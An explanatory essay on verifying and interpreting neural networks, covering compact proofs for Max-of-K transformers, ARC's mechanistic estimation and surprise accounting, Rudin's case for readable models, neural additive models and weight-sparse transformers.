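Understanding a network's mechanism can also make it easier to prove something about every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on a task called Max-of-K, in which a transformer reads K whole numbers and has to return the largest. In their main experiments, K was four and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which allows 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, different sequences. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting points. Each had only one attention layer, with a single head, between the layer that reads the numbers and the layer that produces the answer. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of all sequences.

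In this simple mechanism, the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the answer. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the maximum gets roughly 230,000 times as much weight as a number ten below it. Close numbers are harder to separate. If the other three numbers are all one below the maximum, the maximum gets only about 53% of the total weight.

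Each proof consists of a program and a theorem. The program calculates a number from a transformer's weights. The theorem states that, for any transformer of this architecture, the number is never higher than the transformer's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how many arithmetic operations the program performs.

Without any knowledge of the mechanism, the program has to run the transformer on all 16.8 million sequences. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. In the sequence (5, 60, 17, 22), for example, the maximum is 60 and the last number is 22. The effect of having both 5 and 17 lies between the effects of having only 5 and having only 17. So the program only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. If the transformer is right on all the relevant ones, it is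 also right on the original sequence.

Even shorter proofs are possible because much smaller numbers receive almost no attention. The program can treat them all as one case by assuming that the most harmful one is present. It can also replace a table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern, then allow for the largest error this could cause.

| What the program does | Operations | Accuracy it proves (average) |
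|---|---|---|
| Runs every sequence | about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Checks sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also groups the much smaller numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplifies the attention scores and the path that bypasses attention | about 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. "The network returns the largest number" is a global explanation, since it describes what the transformer does on every sequence, and it agrees with the transformer exactly when the transformer is right. A proof of at least 95.3% accuracy therefore shows that this explanation has a fidelity of at least 95.3% over the entire domain, with no sampling error.

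That still leaves up to 790,000 sequences on which the explanation could be wrong, although the transformers failed on only about 13,000 on average. Unlike a fidelity score, however, the proof shows which sequences it doesn't cover, because the program records the cases it could confirm. An inspector could run the network on the uncovered sequences.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof. Shorter proofs generally relied on more knowledge of the mechanism and established lower accuracy. The accuracy established also depended on how well the claimed mechanism fitted the particular transformer. On average, the strongest pattern in the attention scores was about 620 times as strong as the next one. In transformers where this ratio was higher, proofs that kept only the strongest pattern tended to establish higher accuracy for the same number of operations. The accuracy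 a proof can establish therefore also measures how faithful the claimed mechanism is.

### Small errors that add up

The weakest proofs in the study guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%, even though the transformers were almost always right. These proofs approximated parts of the calculation too crudely, so they had to allow for the worst errors that could result.

This happens with the attention scores, which come from multiplying four tables of weights. If the program multiplies the tables first and then keeps only the strongest pattern in the result, the error is small. Simplifying each table before multiplying takes less computation, but the bound on the total error must then allow for the four small errors combining in the most harmful way, which makes it orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

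If 10,000 errors of 0.001 have independent random signs, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically around 0.1. If they all have the same sign, the sum is 10. A proof must allow for a sum of 10 unless it shows why the errors can't all have the same sign. The simplest way to show that they don't is to calculate the exact result, which the shorter proof was meant to avoid.

Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short reason for a person to find. The leftover values may be noise from training that happens to cancel out. Errors can grow at each layer, so the problem probably gets worse in larger networks. The transformers in the study were small enough to check by brute force, and they lacked the layers of ordinary units that most transformers have between their attention layers.

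### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest calculating how the errors typically behave instead of allowing for the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has adopted this approach. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

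For example, suppose the small network's inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then x₁ − x₂ has mean 0 and variance 2. The average of ReLU over a bell curve centred on zero is the curve's standard deviation divided by √(2π), which here gives 0.564 for each hidden unit, so the network's average output is 1.128. An estimate of that average from running the network on 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.009.

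ARC calls such an estimate mechanistic because it follows from how the network works. Suppose a network reads 20 bits and returns a number, and an analysis of its structure gives no reason to expect an average output other than zero. The network is then tested on 100 of its roughly one million possible inputs and returns 1 every time. Ordinary statistics would put the average close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would put it at about 0.0001, because it includes the 100 known outputs and leaves the estimate for all other inputs at zero. It can rise to 1 only with a structural explanation of why the network always returns 1.

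The benefit would be greatest for rare events. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million runs are enough to estimate the separate probabilities, but seeing the combined event once would take around 10¹⁸ runs.

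ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always keep up with sampling. More precisely, for any network there should be an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that allows a program to reach

squared error ≤ ε² × (variance of the output)

in about the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times. This is the accuracy that sampling achieves. With ε = 0.01, for example, 10,000 runs estimate how often a network says "yes" to within about half a percentage point. To prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer, the program has to be accurate on average over many related questions about the network.

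ARC expects that an explanation in this sense may be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to understand, because only a program has to use it. It could help find defects, but only if somebody first defines what counts as a defect, which a verifier also requires.

The estimate is also not guaranteed to be right, because the conjecture allows the program to be wrong about some questions as long as it is accurate on average. The program doesn't have to be able to check the explanation either. ARC imagines another program creating the explanation during training by following how the network changes. This could multiply the computation needed for training by at most a constant, which may be practical, but whoever uses the estimate has to trust the explanation.

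### Measuring how much an explanation leaves unexplained

In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks for testing these ideas. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks. ARC has worked most on those that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

To decide whether it fully understands a network, ARC uses a method it calls surprise accounting. Surprise is measured in bits, and an observation that had a 50% chance of turning out as it did adds one bit. The total has two parts:

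total surprise = surprise in the facts that the explanation uses + surprise that remains in the result

An explanation that just lists every output leaves nothing unexplained, but the list contains a lot of surprise. ARC considers a network fully understood when the surprise in the explanation plus the surprise it leaves unexplained is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. Finding a good network in training always takes some luck or effort, and a full explanation shouldn't need more coincidences than that.

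The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs. The network has six linear regions, and ARC explains its accuracy as follows:

1. Check the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of four particular weights is larger than 1 in size. This adds 14 bits and determines how the regions are arranged.
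2. In four of the regions, check which input has the larger coefficient. This adds 4 bits and shows that the network is always right there.
3. In the other two regions, check that the coefficients of the two inputs are equal to within about one part in 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, this adds 11 bits for each region, or 22 in total.

The last step gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, which is what ARC measured. That leaves nothing to explain, so the total is 40 bits. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about that many bits of selection to make those coefficients almost equal.

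The analysis also led ARC to build by hand a network that makes no errors. Its weights show that, after it has read both numbers, its two hidden units hold ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the same as in the small network from the first section. ARC's network compares these values to determine which number is smaller, while the small network adds them.

### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every region counts as a full explanation only in very small networks. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and each region adds at least one bit to the explanation. The weights of a 432-parameter network, stored at 32 bits each, take up 13,824 bits, so training can't have selected for more information than that. A list of the network's regions could easily be longer.

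ARC's next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Instead of checking every region, ARC used approximate symmetries, which let one check cover several similar regions. The estimates were about as efficient as sampling. ARC says it more or less fully understands this network, but is less certain of that than it is for the smaller one.

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, is right 95.3% of the time and has 16 hidden units. ARC found recognisable calculations in five of them. One approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others take the largest number with one position left out and subtract the most recent number from it.

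Maximums of this kind are enough to solve the task. For the sequence 3, 9, 7, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 9, 7 and 9. The maximum drops to 7 only when 9 is left out, so 9 is the largest number and 7 is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden units that is right 99% of the time.

But the handmade network doesn't explain the trained one. Most of the other eleven hidden units have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to units in its own design. The descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and ARC has not worked out how their errors affect the output. Gross and colleagues had a similar problem with small errors. As a result, ARC could not use what it knew about the network to estimate its accuracy well.

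By contrast, it is easy to estimate the network's accuracy by sampling. Running it on 10,000 random sequences gives an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has posed an open challenge to match this precision mechanistically with the same amount of compute, and says that success on most of its larger models would be a major breakthrough. A full understanding under surprise accounting would be even harder to achieve. Today's language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so fully understanding a language model would presumably include understanding how it does such tasks.

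### Progress on networks with random weights

Since then, ARC has done better with much larger networks, but only before they are trained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that estimates a network's average output from its weights when the inputs follow a bell curve. The networks are made of ordinary layers of units, with weights drawn at random.

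The program extends the calculation shown above for the small network to many layers. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out the average and variance of each unit in the first layer, and how the units vary together. It uses these to calculate the same quantities for the second layer, and so on. After the first ReLU, the values no longer follow a bell curve, so the program can also track higher-order quantities that describe the deviation. Tracking more of them usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

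For networks with n units in each layer and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that the time needed to reach a small enough error ε grows as follows:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | in proportion to n²/ε² |
| Their best method | in proportion to n/ε² |

The proof assumes that the units apply a polynomial instead of ReLU. The error is an average over random choices of the weights, so the proof doesn't rule out a large error on a particular network.

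In experiments on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller when they had four. Both methods used the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

Wu and colleagues also estimated the probability of a rare event, in which a unit near the end of the network exceeds a high threshold. One version of their method used about as much compute as running the network on 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695, because the event usually doesn't occur in any of them. The new method had a typical error of less than 30% even for probabilities a hundred times lower.

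Training makes the problem harder. Random weights have no special structure, so the program can treat most small effects as unrelated. Training creates structure, and a program that doesn't account for it may leave out effects that matter. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with a very wide hidden layer where only the last set of weights is trained. Wu and colleagues successfully used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They think this may be because the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random.

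They leave trained networks as an open problem, along with networks whose weights somebody chose to mislead the estimate. In both cases, they expect that a program would need information about how the weights were chosen, such as a training record. A regulator who receives only the finished network would not have that record.

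## Does building the network to be readable solve the problem?

Every method so far starts with a finished network and tries to describe it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this is the wrong place to start when a decision can seriously harm someone, as in medicine or criminal justice. The argument goes as follows:

1. If an explanation matched the network on every input, it could replace the network, and nobody would need the network any more.
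2. If it doesn't match, it is wrong about some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people can't tell when.
3. High-stakes decisions should therefore come from a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. Such a model is its own explanation, so the two always match.

### A true description can leave things out

An explanation that matches a network perfectly makes the network unnecessary only if people can also read the explanation. The formula |x₁ − x₂| could replace the small network from the first section because it is both exact and readable. A list of a million rules could also match its network exactly, but people would find the list no easier to read than the network.

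The second step assumes that an explanation gives a definite answer for every input. This is correct for explanations as Rudin defines them, which are separate models meant to reproduce most of the network's behaviour. But the statement "y never exceeds 1" is true of the small network everywhere on the unit square, even though the statement could not replace the network. A surrogate with a proven error margin is also true wherever the margin holds.

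Rudin accepts that an explanation can be correct and still omit too much. For example, a heat map can show which parts of a photograph influenced a classifier. But for a picture of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same, so they didn't show why the classifier ranked one label above the other.

An incomplete but true explanation is safer for an inspector than one that is wrong in unknown places, as long as the inspector can tell what it leaves out. Rudin's argument therefore works well against surrogates tested only on samples. It is weaker against partial descriptions that come with a proof, though such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks.

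### When a simple model is accurate enough

Rudin claims that simple models often perform about as well as deep networks on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful features such as age or income. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula and more than 130 inputs, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. According to Rudin, three rules about age and past crimes predict this as accurately. They also leave less room for data-entry mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

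Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

These examples all involve structured data. Rudin grants that deep learning has a large advantage on images and that readability is harder to define there, but thinks some forms of readability are possible without losing accuracy.

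### One curve per feature

A neural additive model keeps neural networks but restricts how they combine features. Each feature has its own small network, and the model adds up their outputs:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For a yes-or-no decision, the model outputs yes if the total is at least zero. Each small network has only one input, so a program can plot its output as a curve. The curves and the constant β are the whole model. A regulator who wants to know how a bank's model uses age can look at the age curve.

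A program can also compute the curves exactly. A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer of 64 units has at most 65 straight pieces, so the curves of a model with 20 such networks have at most 1,300 pieces in total. By comparison, an ordinary network with 20 inputs and one hidden layer of 300 units can have about 8 × 10³⁰ linear regions.

The disadvantage is that features can't interact. Any additive model must satisfy

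f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1)

because each side includes both curves' values at 0 and at 1. The small network gives 0 on the left and 2 on the right, so no additive model can reproduce it. None can even classify the four corners correctly, because the two positive corners would need a higher total than the two negative ones. The additive model with the smallest average squared error over the square returns 2/3 at all four corners.

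Adding a surface for each pair of features would solve this problem, but 20 features would require 190 surfaces. On structured data, the loss of accuracy may be small. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models have achieved competitive accuracy on such data.

### Readable curves can still leave hard questions

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, studied how hard it is to answer questions about additive models that make yes-or-no decisions.

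| Question | Additive model, few possible values per feature | Neural additive model, continuous features | Ordinary neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these fields guarantee this decision? | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that does? | Polynomial | coNP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How few fields must change to reverse it? | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
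| Is this field irrelevant for everyone? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

If each of 20 fields has ten possible values, a program needs only 200 runs of the small networks to find how far each field can move the total. Those runs are enough to answer the first three questions. An ordinary network with the same fields has 10²⁰ possible inputs. When the fields are continuous, finding the lowest point of a small network's curve is easy if the network has one hidden layer. It can become hard in deep networks, because each layer can multiply the number of pieces in the curve.

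The last question, whether a field ever changes a decision, is the only global one, and it is still hard to answer for additive models. As with linear models, answering it for a field with a small effect means solving a subset-sum problem. An inspector can work out any applicant's decision from the curves, but may need a long search to find out whether a surname ever matters.

Rounding each field's contribution can help here too, because a program can then list the possible totals. Bassan and colleagues use this idea to count how many ways of filling in the other fields preserve a decision. The same list would show whether a field ever matters.

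### Proving which features decided a case

The 2026 paper by Bassan and colleagues finds the smallest set of features that guarantees one decision, as long as the others change by no more than ε:

1. For each curve, a verifier estimates how far the total could move towards the opposite decision if that feature changed by up to ε. It repeatedly halves the range of possible answers until the program can rank the features. The features can all be processed in parallel.
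2. The program sorts the features by this effect.
3. It uses repeated halving again to find how many of the most influential features must stay fixed.

With 20 features, the last step takes about five calls to the verifier, while trying every set would take about a million. The table compares the method with the usual one-at-a-time procedure, which tests the least sensitive features first and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set.

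| Data | Features, new method | Time | Features, usual procedure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 36 seconds | 16.3 | 637 seconds |
| Credit | 3.8 | 133 seconds | 3.8 | 408 seconds |
| FICO HELOC (home-equity loans) | 5.6 | 318 seconds | 9.5 | 250 seconds |

Bassan and colleagues also replaced each call to the verifier with a check of 1,000 evenly spaced points. Each explanation then took only five to seven seconds, but the verifier later confirmed just 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on the home-equity data. A curve can have a narrow dip between two sampled points, so someone who relies on a rough plot can misjudge even a readable model.

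### Sending easy decisions through small networks

Brassart and Simon (2025), in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, make only part of a system readable. They combine a large network with one or more small ones, and the system outputs yes if any of these networks does. The small networks are binarized, so a program can convert them into the decision diagrams described earlier.

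Whenever a diagram outputs yes, the whole system does too, so the diagram is a partial global explanation that is true for every input. If a small network doesn't use an applicant's sex, changing the applicant's sex can't reverse an approval that came from that network.

The table shows what share of the positive cases that the system recognised were also recognised by a small network.

| Data | Binary inputs | Covered by one small network | Covered by three | F1, ordinary network | F1, combined system |
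|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 18 | 75% | 87% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Titanic survival | 16 | 80% | 95% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Diabetes | 29 | 87% | 97% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Income | 113 | 94% | 97% | 0.80 | 0.78 |

(The F1 scores are for three small networks with a different penalty for false positives, so they don't show the exact price of this coverage.)

If a small network wrongly classifies a case as positive, the large network can't correct the error. On the income data, the combined system correctly identified 66% of negative cases, compared with 78% for the ordinary network. It identified more of the positive cases, 90% compared with 83%.

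Negative decisions have no such explanation, because the system returns a negative only if the large network does too. If a positive decision means approving a loan, applicants who are refused get no explanation.

Compilation time is another obstacle. With ten hidden units, compiling took 103 seconds for 20 inputs and about 45 minutes for 25. If time keeps growing at that rate, a small network using all 113 inputs of the income data would take far too long to compile, so the 94% may overstate how many decisions a diagram can explain in practice.

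### Transformers with few connections

Language models need a different approach, because a word's effect depends on the words around it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually keeping fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

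The models predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the same type of mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then copies the type of mark to the end of the text.

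Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. The mechanism suggested that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, an error nobody had written a specification for. Gao and colleagues confirmed the error in the full model and also found it in similarly capable ordinary models.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability. GPUs are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights prevent this. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both scale and computation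 as unsolved problems.

Another option is to limit how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons per layer, of which only eight can be active at a time. An ordinary model needed only an eighth as many neurons to predict the stories equally well. But when another language model described individual neurons and used its descriptions to predict when they would be active, it was right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the ordinary one. For 14 of 15 additional prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons was enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability that the model gave its answer, though each circuit explains only one prompt.

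### Small circuits can still be wrong

None of these circuits comes with a proof of faithfulness. Gao and colleagues tested theirs on sample prompts, replacing every node outside the circuit with its average value. Removing the circuit itself severely damaged performance on the task. They acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, in which nodes outside the circuit can take any value that occurs in the training data.

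*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, then tried the same kind of search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". The search can apparently assemble a circuit for something the model doesn't normally do.

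In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. The search for circuits used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many circuits almost always chose the wrong word.

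Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training. The tests replaced nodes left out of a circuit with zeros, which usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their average values. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits needed about 100 nodes even for choosing between "he" and "she".

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, start from a single weight instead of a chosen task. They remove the weight, find the text where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short program that describes when the weight matters. They accept the description if it accounts for at least three quarters of the weight's effect on new text and applies to no more than half of that text.

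Such descriptions were reliable for 15% of the sampled non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models. The rate was 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4% in another ordinary model. Sparse training helps, but about 85% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's model have no reliable description. Knowing when a weight matters also doesn't fully explain what it does.

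### Networks already in use

A bank could follow Rudin's advice by replacing its existing network with an additive model trained on its loan data. The new model's curves would explain its own decisions but would not show how the old network had treated past applicants. Rudin also sees a commercial obstacle, since companies that charge for predictions could lose their profits if a simple public model did equally well.

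Brassart and Simon's approach also requires a new system, and they leave extending it to existing networks for future work. Gao and colleagues have tried to connect a sparse model to an existing one. They train the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the internal values of each model into those of the other at every layer. In a four-layer model, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the existing model, which became much more likely to choose the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different coding task.

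They suggest building such sparse models only for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, because covering everything a leading model does would take too much computation. But a bridged sparse model is still a surrogate, so even a perfect explanation of it could miss a defect in the existing network.
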